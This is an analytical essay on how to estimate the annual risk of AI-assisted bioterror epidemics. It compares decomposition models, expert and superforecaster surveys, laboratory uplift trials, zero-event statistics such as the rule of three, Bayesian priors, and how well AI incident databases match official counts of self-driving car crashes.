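**Operational success** means succeeding at everything a laboratory test leaves out, such as avoiding the police. There are no direct data, so Righetti looked at comparable undertakings. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured their target (6%), and of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded (78%). The true rate probably lies somewhere in this wide range. The report's summary tables mislabel these success rates as the share of people who would be stopped, and its text mentions 50% where the table has 26%. Using 50% for STEM graduates and others raises the final estimate only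 from 0.16% to 0.20%.

**Attempts per person** is the weakest input. It measures how many capable people would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti counts about two past cases of STEM graduates who might have done so, which he treats as 0.01 attempts per million person-years. He also puts plots against American presidents at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. But the American population since 1945 amounts to about 19 billion person-years, so the 400 million must either refer to a much narrower group or be too low. Using the whole population would give a rate of about 0.002 per million. Some experts and forecasters in the survey gave estimates as high as 100 per million, which Righetti considers unreasonable.

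His final values are judgments informed by these comparisons. For biology PhDs, he gives a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million. Biology PhDs make up a sixth of the capable people in the table but three-quarters of the risk, so this guess has a large effect on the result.

Righetti bases his estimate of the chance that a release becomes an epidemic partly on private conversations, and he withholds details that could help an attacker. He multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus and an 80% chance that it would spread. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. Without the rounding, the baseline falls to 0.13%.

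A final input, the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs, affects the expected harm but not the frequency. Righetti uses 2.5 million, based on natural epidemics.

### Adding AI to the model

Righetti then supposes that future AI passes two tests. It raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

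| Chance of an attack per year | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total | Chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.81% | 0.16% |
| With the specified AI | 1.21% | 3.43% | 1.04% | 5.68% | 1.14% |

Only part of the sevenfold increase follows from the laboratory test. Raising the success rate of STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, with nothing else changed, roughly triples the chance of an epidemic, from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would double the success rate of biology PhDs and multiply that of the third group by ten, which raises the chance to 0.69%. Finally, he assumes that people without biology doctorates would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI could help, which raises it to 1.14%.

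These further assumptions are reasonable. An AI that can coach an engineer through a virology procedure would presumably help a biologist too. But a reader who sees "sevenfold" might think the laboratory test alone would establish that figure.

Righetti uses the same operational success rate in both scenarios, even though the AI is supposed to help with planning. This is another judgment, though it may be right. Righetti reasons that people who can succeed in the laboratory today are unusually capable and so tend to have good practical skills too. If AI let less capable people reach that stage, their weaker practical skills would roughly cancel out the help with planning.

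The ratio between the scenarios is still better supported than either number alone. Both numbers include the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic as a factor, so it cancels out of the ratio. If the true chance were 2%, the baseline would be ten times too high, but the increase would still be sevenfold.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. These estimates only modestly support Righetti's figures, because the reviewers had read his draft and may have anchored on it. Even so, some of them gave 90% ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

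### Asking experts for the whole answer

Researchers can ask people for the overall probability instead of estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

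The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is a forecast for 2028, not a rate for a world without AI. It includes whatever help from AI each expert already expected by then. Most of them may have expected little, because they thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team in April 2025, so the condition for the higher estimate had already been met.

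*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of a second group, surveyed later. Those 77 forecasters' median probability of an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was still 0.3%, though we might have expected it to be closer to 1.5%. The two groups were different people answering slightly different questions, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result. But the comparison suggests that what people say they would think if something happened is a poor guide to what people think once it has happened.

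The forecasters also disagreed more than the medians suggest. In the second survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. It is less clear how much generalist forecasters differ from experts. The institute describes the two groups' results in the first survey as similar. However, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally predicted lower catastrophic risks from biology than specialists did, except for natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%.

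The estimates from all three approaches look reassuringly close:

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Terrorist attack with at least 2,749 deaths, any weapon, 1968–2007 | 0.3–1.1% (converted from the 40-year figures) |
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, caused by one to five people | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% |
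| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3% (middle half 0.005–1%) |

But they describe different events, so they don't confirm each other. The experts' epidemic has to be ten times as deadly as Righetti's, which should make it rarer, but states and large groups could also cause it, which should make it more common. Parry and colleagues also count laboratory accidents, which aren't misuse. The sources also aren't fully independent, since Righetti used results from the institute's first survey to set some of his inputs.

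### What a laboratory trial can measure

Researchers can still create an unexposed group in one setting, the uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work on a task with or without AI and compare the results. Randomization makes the groups similar in skill and motivation, a similarity we can't assume when comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't.

The main published example is a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could also use mid-2025 large language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

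Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore makes a fivefold improvement on these tasks unlikely, but it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

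*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of ratio, dividing the performance of people using AI by that of people using ordinary tools. It also recommends a third group in which the AI works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. It points out that many earlier studies were too small or lacked a control group, and that finding no significant difference shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless the study can rule out a dangerous effect.

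If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, a problem that also arises in disproportionality analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, but multiplying a baseline by infinity doesn't produce a usable estimate of risk.

Even a precise ratio would measure only one step of an attack. The participants were volunteers who were given laboratory materials, and nobody was trying to stop them. In Righetti's model, doubling the laboratory success of STEM graduates raises the total chance of an epidemic by about a fifth, from 0.16% to 0.19%, because most of the baseline risk comes from people who already have doctorates. A fivefold increase raises it to 0.29%, or 1.8 times the baseline. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also raised their risk estimates by less than the increase in laboratory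 success. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

A trial also can't show how often attacks would happen without AI. If AI makes attacks five times as likely, the consequences depend on whether they would otherwise happen once in 100 years or once in 100,000. Similarly, a drug that doubles the risk of an illness may do great harm if the illness is common but very little if it is extremely rare.

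The trial was a rare chance to test the forecasters whose judgments are used in place of a measured rate. Before the results were known, the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Each group had few respondents, so these differences may partly be luck. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

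So experts on viruses greatly overestimated how easily beginners can do laboratory work, which affects any estimate of the baseline. That doesn't prove their overall risk estimates are too high. The 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median of 0.18%, not far below everyone else's. But if specialists can be wrong by a factor of four or more about an eight-week experiment in their own field, we should not expect them to do better at estimating how many people want to start an epidemic.

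The result is also getting old, and as of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. A control group without AI will also become harder to maintain, because people who have used AI at school and work for years bring what they learned from it into the laboratory, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers.

### Whether the numbers help anyone decide

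Critics of such estimates can point to a long record of problems. Righetti himself notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. A 2005 survey put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but a single five-year period could not have shown whether that was a good estimate. A figure such as 0.15% has two significant digits, so a reader may reasonably assume that it is based on measurement. That is true of the number of degrees potential attackers hold, but nobody has measured their intentions.

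Combining several doubtful estimates can make the result look more certain than it is. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average their tail models because the average could have a misleadingly narrow interval. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the forecasters' answers moved closer together after they saw the trial result and each other's answers. They may have learned something, or they may only have copied one another.

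Righetti defends using a simple model on the grounds that officials and companies have to decide anyway, and the model at least shows which assumptions they are relying on. Someone who thinks his figure for attempts is ten times too high can change it and see that the risk falls tenfold, whereas a bare claim that the risk is "low" gives others nothing to check. I think he is right, provided that people use the whole range of estimates.

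For some decisions, the range is good enough. Righetti values the harm from the AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of that harm would be worth buying anywhere in the range, since even the lowest value gives a benefit of $5 billion. But a measure that prevented all of the harm and cost $200 billion a year would be worth buying only if the harm exceeded $200 billion a year, and the model can't establish whether it does. Even the first decision depends on the range being roughly right. If the true harm were a twentieth of Righetti's lowest value, the safeguard would cost four times as much as it saved.

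These estimates are harder to use as a background rate. Righetti's baseline ranges from one epidemic every 5,000 years to one every 70 years, a factor of about 70. Published background rates for the type of brain clot reported after AstraZeneca's vaccine differed by a factor of eight, and researchers had obtained those rates by counting patients.

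## What zero catastrophes, or one, can show

A year without a catastrophe is evidence that could narrow Righetti's range, and statisticians have a standard way of calculating how strong that evidence is. For catastrophic misuse, it is very weak so far.

### The rule of three

The Poisson distribution, which gave the intervals around the counts of blood clots, also works for a count of zero. If events happen at a rate r and we observe n units of exposure, the expected number of events is r × n, and

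chance of no events = e^(−r × n)

where e is about 2.718. To find an upper limit for the rate, we look for the value of r that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives r × n = 2.996, or roughly 3, so

upper 95% limit on the rate ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. It appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, but most writers credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who discussed it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

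*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks that article's example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The new agent may well be safer, but 167 patients are too few to show it, because even the old agent had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in a group that small.

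When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to keep 3/n in mind whenever they read a complication rate of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat the limit of 3/n as a worst case and propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate of the risk, which would be 0.24% for the contrast agent. Mistaking the limit for an estimate can make a rare reaction look common. In their guidance, regulators tell drug companies to use the rule of three for some reactions that doctors reported only after a medicine went on sale. If nobody had the reaction in a trial of 300 people, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 100, even if the true risk is one in a million.

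### Why a billion users don't help

By early April 2021, health services in Europe had given about 34 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. If an illness had followed none of those doses, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its risk at about 0.09 cases per million doses, which would be low enough to reassure most patients.

Three years without an AI-assisted catastrophe give an upper limit of one catastrophe a year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT gives almost four years and a limit of about 0.8 a year. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, so the limit rules out very little.

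Counting user-years instead of years does not lower the limit for the whole world, though an AI company might argue for it because so many people use chatbots. If a billion people use them for a year and no catastrophe follows, the limit is 3 per billion user-years, which sounds much better than the figure for the vaccine. But a billion users accumulate a billion user-years every year, so the limit for the whole world is still 3 catastrophes a year.

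The number of users always cancels out. With N users over T years, the limit is 3 / (N × T) per user-year, and multiplying by N to get the yearly total leaves 3 / T. The same happens when counting queries instead of users.

The vaccine's limit has the same property, since 0.09 cases per million doses would mean about three cases in the next 34 million doses. But a patient deciding whether to have a vaccine cares about the risk from one dose, which is tiny. With catastrophes, the total matters, because three would be terrible however many people had used a chatbot that year.

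If use is growing, dividing by users gives a weaker limit than counting years alone. Suppose 200 million, 500 million and 800 million people use chatbots in three successive years without a catastrophe. That makes 1.5 billion user-years and a limit of 2 catastrophes per billion user-years. If a billion people use chatbots in the fourth year, the limit for that year is 2 catastrophes, twice the limit from counting years. This assumes that risk grows in proportion to use, which may be wrong because most new users have no interest in attacking anyone.

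### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

Analysts can use the rule of three to identify rates that are too high to believe, but not to compare lower ones. To compare those, they use a likelihood ratio, which divides the chance of an observation under one hypothesis by its chance under another.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% with more capable AI. These forecasts are useful as rival hypotheses, and the table treats both as constant rates.

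| Observation | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No epidemic in three years | 99.1% | 95.6% | 1.04 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One epidemic in three years | 0.9% | 4.3% | 4.8 to 1 for the higher rate |

Three years without a catastrophe barely distinguish the two rates, because both make such a period very likely. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 49% chance. Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the likelihood ratio for the lower rate by only e^0.012, or about 1.012, so it would take about 192 such years to reach a ratio of ten.

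Testing safeguards this way would take even longer. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. If those estimates were right, the measures would remove about two-thirds of the risk, but it would take about 270 years without a catastrophe to favor 0.4% over 1.25% by ten to one.

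A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, favoring a yearly rate of 1.5% over 0.3% by about five to one. Under the German regulator's rule, one case in three years would be a safety signal if the yearly rate were 0.3% (0.009 epidemics expected), but not if it were 1.5% (0.045 expected).

Even so, a ratio of five to one between these rates doesn't show that AI caused the epidemic. The risk might have been 1.5% a year all along, in which case the epidemic would have been just as likely without AI. Only evidence about the attack itself could show which explanation is right. One epidemic in three years would also be consistent with rates well above 1.5%. At 10% a year, the chance of seeing exactly one in that time would be 22%. The 95% interval for the rate would run from one epidemic every 120 years to almost two a year.

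People may also try to influence the count, because a single case matters so much. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers using the absence of AI incidents as a reason to relax limits on AI development, and warns that someone who wants to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents. Few people would start an epidemic to influence policy, but after an attack had caused one, someone might fabricate evidence that the attacker had used AI.

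### How much depends on the starting estimate

A likelihood ratio shows how far to change an opinion, but the result also depends on the opinion someone held before, known as the prior. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person gives the 1.5% rate a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, and both assign the remaining probability to a 0.3% rate. After one epidemic in three years, the first person should raise the chance to 35% and the second to 98%. They still disagree, although both have seen the same evidence and calculated correctly. After three years without an epidemic, they would be at 9.7% and 89.7%, almost where they started.

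People who agree on a best estimate can still differ in how confident they are in it. Winkler and colleagues describe a prior as a set of imaginary earlier observations. For the new contrast agent, they started from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assumed they were 95% sure that the true risk was below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 earlier patients. Adding the 167 real patients without a reaction lowers the estimate to 0.022%, about a seventh of the starting value. If the prior had been equivalent to 5,000 earlier patients, with the same starting risk of 0.15%, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.145%.

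The same calculation works for epidemics. The three people in the table all start with an estimate of 0.3% a year, but one holds it as firmly as if it came from 10 years of observation, another as if from 100, and the third as if from 1,000.

| Imaginary years of earlier observation | Estimate after three quiet years | Estimate after one epidemic in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23% a year | 7.9% a year |
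| 100 | 0.29% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% |

These three people would be hard to tell apart before an epidemic, but their estimates would differ by a factor of 20 afterwards. A survey that asks only for a best estimate therefore doesn't show how people would revise it after the first case.

More data would eventually make estimates from different priors converge, but not soon. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the prior can have a strong influence when an event's true probability is about 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of observations. With one observation a year and a risk of 0.3% a year, that covers about the first 333 years.

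Statisticians sometimes try to avoid the problem with a noninformative prior, which is supposed to add no information to the data. Winkler and colleagues compare several in common use and find that they give very different estimates when no events have been observed. If we treat each of three years without an event as one trial, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 20% a year, the Jeffreys prior gives 12.5%, and a third gives zero. None of these is a sensible estimate of the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

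Engineers who assess self-driving cars use a more modest approach. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only part of a prior and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about the rest. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the epidemic risk is at most 0.3% a year and has no other opinion. To test a limit of 1.5% a year, the most pessimistic assumption puts the remaining 20% just above that limit. Three years without an epidemic then raise the guaranteed confidence that the risk is at most 1.5% from 80% to only 80.6%.

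A cautious assumption about the rate of an event that has never happened can also make a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues became interested in these problems when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives, and before her result it had given none. Using the rule of three's upper limit for that rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The researchers' own estimate, which also drew on medical experts' opinions, was 5.3%.

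A cautiously high background rate can hide the significance of an attack. If nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic in the past 50 years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% a year. An analyst who used that limit as the background rate would expect 0.18 epidemics in three years, so one epidemic in that time would not count as a signal. It would count as one if the background rate were 0.3% a year.

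### When models change every few months

These calculations assume that the rate is constant, that attacks are independent and that someone would detect every one.

It is hard to defend assuming a constant rate while AI is changing so fast. Suppose the rate of epidemics starts at 0.3% a year and doubles every year. The chance of three years without an epidemic would be 97.9%, compared with 99.1% if the rate stayed at 0.3%. Three such years would barely help distinguish the two cases, but by the tenth year the rate in the first case would have reached about 1.5 epidemics a year. When the rate changes, the rule of three gives an upper limit only on its average over the years already observed.

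*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that claims about a chatbot's reliability depend on its weights, standing instructions, filters and other settings. A change to any of these can invalidate part of an earlier assessment, and researchers have found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If only the current model's record counts, and that model came out three months ago, the upper limit is 12 catastrophes a year.

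Older evidence is still useful if we have reason to believe the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyzes this for self-driving cars moved to a new environment. Safe driving in the old environment adds confidence only to the extent that engineers believe the new one is no worse, and the benefit levels off however long the earlier record is. For AI misuse, people disagree about whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one. Companies keep making their models more capable and changing the safeguards.

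Attacks aren't independent either, because attackers copy each other. Three years without an attack suggest an upper limit of about one original attack a year, but if each one inspired four imitations, the limit for all attacks would be five a year. Doubts about independence can also undermine a long record of success. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how confident a skeptic of independence should be as software keeps passing its tests. The skeptic's confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, while someone who assumes independence becomes almost certain that the software is reliable. One interpretation is that a very long run of passes may mean the tests are too similar to reveal a fault.

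Cases may have occurred even if none were recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of drug studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If investigators would recognize only a tenth of AI-assisted catastrophes, three years with none on record would give an upper limit of ten a year instead of one.

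People would notice 100,000 deaths but might not discover that someone had caused them deliberately. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recalls that in 1763 Jeffery Amherst, a British commander in North America, plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox using contaminated blankets. About a hundred Native Americans died in Ohio Country that year, and it is still unclear how many died because of the plan rather than other outbreaks. It would also be difficult to establish that the attacker had used AI.

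### "No catastrophe so far" and "no data"

Many people find it reassuring that chatbots have had hundreds of millions of users for years without causing a catastrophe. They argue that if AI made catastrophic attacks likely, we would probably have seen one by now, so the risk must be low.

This argument is sound if "likely" means something like once a month, because the chance of three years without a catastrophe would then be practically zero. Even at one catastrophe a year, it would be only 5%. Predictions of frequent AI-assisted catastrophes from 2023 onwards have therefore failed. But the argument doesn't work for a risk of 1.5% a year. At that risk, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 95.6%, and there would still be an average of at least 1,500 deaths a year.

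A more persuasive version starts with people who already have the necessary skills. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, told the publication that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because "they're busy". The record of attacks is evidence that few experts want to cause mass deaths, and it covers far more than three years.

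The rarity of attacks by biology PhDs doesn't rule out a high risk from people who gain the same skills through AI. If the United States had produced 10,000 biology PhDs every year since the anthrax letters of 2001, they would have accumulated about 3 million person-years. With no catastrophic attack among them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one attack per million person-years. Righetti counts 20 million science and engineering graduates worldwide with enough money for such a project. If AI made them as capable as biology PhDs, the same limit would allow up to 20 attacks a year. The true rate is surely far lower, but the record of PhDs can't prove that.

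A record without incidents also reflects the restrictions in force at the time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* calls the absence of incidents "weak evidence" for relaxing limits on AI development, and says a safe record under those limits would probably not show that development without them was safe. Similarly, a lack of attacks while companies block dangerous requests doesn't show that they could safely stop blocking them.

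The opposite argument is that because no such catastrophe has happened, we have no data and so can't put a limit on how high the risk might be. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a careful case that the data are missing for the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for AI. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that when an event has never happened, years without one can't override people's priors, so an estimate mainly reflects the assumptions behind it. The example of the three people who all began at 0.3% shows that this concern is justified.

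The years without a catastrophe still rule out rates well above one a year. Information about the steps of an attack can also help. If most novices can't complete the laboratory work even with AI, that lowers any reasonable estimate of the rate, even though nobody has attempted an attack. Attempts and other lesser events are more frequent and may provide further evidence.

People can use the supposed lack of data to support opposite policies, either banning a technology because the risk might be enormous or leaving it alone because nobody has demonstrated any risk. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn about using it to justify inaction. They accept that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect some risks. They also argue that people defending tobacco and fossil fuels used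 such demands to delay regulation. They propose that regulators start by actively gathering evidence about AI risks. A government that waited for the number of epidemics to provide ten-to-one evidence that the risk was 0.3% a year rather than 1.5% could wait almost two centuries. If the risk were really 1.5%, we should expect about three epidemics in that time.

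## How well public AI incident databases track known rates

Common harms such as car crashes and scams produce evidence much faster than epidemics do, so a reliable record of them would be valuable. Some people already treat the AI incident databases as such a record. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported the blog post as a study, under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

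The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Researchers can check whether a database tracks how often a harm occurs only if they have a more complete count from another source. Most AI harms have no such count, but regulators do count crashes of self-driving cars.

### Self-driving cars in California

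Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the collision reports to test the AI Incident Database (AIID). It counted the AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 by month, and compared the counts from 2019 onwards with the DMV's. The AIID had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

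The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean the two counts rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, modeled on the stages of an epidemic. These run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rare incidents, rapid expansion and two endemic phases (with and without effective controls) to incidents that are rare because controls work. A rule chose the phase from the size of that month's count, relative to the average for its series, and from the trend over three months. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone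 would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) / (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062

Agreement in this test could not have exceeded 46%, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and the DMV series never entered that phase. In the remaining months, the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance, which is still too low for a regulator to rely on.

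The paper also describes the comparison as covering 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. Eighty-five months from January 2019 would end in January 2026, almost a year after the last AIID incident in the study. If the researchers counted the extra months as having no incidents, the match would look worse than it was.

The lists also differ in scope. The 75 AIID incidents include some from outside California, and one concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which would not be reported to the DMV because it is not a collision. A list restricted to driverless cars in California might have matched the DMV's more closely.

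Still, the AIID missed a change that a useful monitor should have caught. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the DMV's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID recorded slightly more vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the increase was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to news coverage.

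### How news coverage distorts the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved and make a record of it. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

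Some harms reach incident databases much more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. They think terrorism-related incidents are less likely to appear, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organizations.

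Slow harms often leave no event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example. People also hide some uses of AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that unauthorized use at school or work may be common but rarely reported. Even when an incident is recorded in a database, editors often cannot be sure of its cause or the extent of the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes this uncertainty as unavoidable.

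Reports can also arrive late. In Abraham and colleagues' study, the average delay for vehicle incidents was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, half the reports arrived within a day, but a few took so long that the average delay was 17 days. Counts for the most recent months are therefore too low. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, which divides the count so far by the share of reports that would normally have arrived by then. If that share is a fifth, a count of 3 incidents becomes an estimate of 15. But the correction also magnifies chance variation, since one extra early report would add five incidents to the estimate.

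### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models applied to the AIID alone cannot identify the phase of a harm. They propose that panels of specialists identify it instead, using the models as one source of evidence. Health agencies classified the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in a similar way when case counts were incomplete.

To show that experts could succeed where the models failed, the researchers analyzed the vehicle incidents without using the DMV's data. They excluded incidents outside California and those involving Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of crashes depends mainly on miles driven. They then used the news reports to identify three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its withdrawal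 in October 2023. They write that this allowed them to identify two of the most important changes in their charts.

This is weak evidence for panels. No panel met, and the researchers had the DMV's figures for other parts of their study, so they may have known which changes to look for. The dates don't match closely either. The nearest shifts their algorithm found in the DMV series were in December 2021, six months before the incident that marked Cruise's arrival, and August 2023, two months before Cruise withdrew.

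The assumption that cars don't become more dangerous per mile is a bigger problem, because experts who make it can't discover an increase in danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in where and how widely companies used the cars, not changes in the underlying risk. The assumption would be wrong for deliberate misuse, because attackers try to do more harm.

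A fairer test would be to give several panels the AIID's entries on a harm with a good official record, withhold that record, and then compare the panels' answers with it. The harm would have to be obscure enough that the experts didn't already know what the record showed. If the panels scored far above 0.062, the case for using them would be much stronger.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars as a proxy for exposure. GitHub is a code-sharing website where users bookmark projects by giving them stars. The researchers added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years, because old tools fall out of use. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake".

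They then predicted monthly incidents from the stars, the searches and a smooth trend over time, and measured excess risk as the gap between the actual and predicted numbers. Across 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, excess risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

Abraham and colleagues found a similar jump when they varied the settings, although one check with apparently the same settings dated it to September 2021. They consider the result robust enough to inform a diagnosis. But similar results from the same incidents could all be wrong, and there is no independent count to check them against. The researchers say the results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per deepfake.

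Star counts can be misleading. In the latest months, February to September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study. A more detailed version of the analysis still labeled the period "Rare Mitigated", largely because the number of stars had also grown. Many people who star a face-swapping tool on GitHub never use it for fraud, and criminals who pay for a commercial service may never visit GitHub. If a popular video persuaded 100,000 programmers to star one of the tools, the estimated risk would fall even though the actual risk had not changed.

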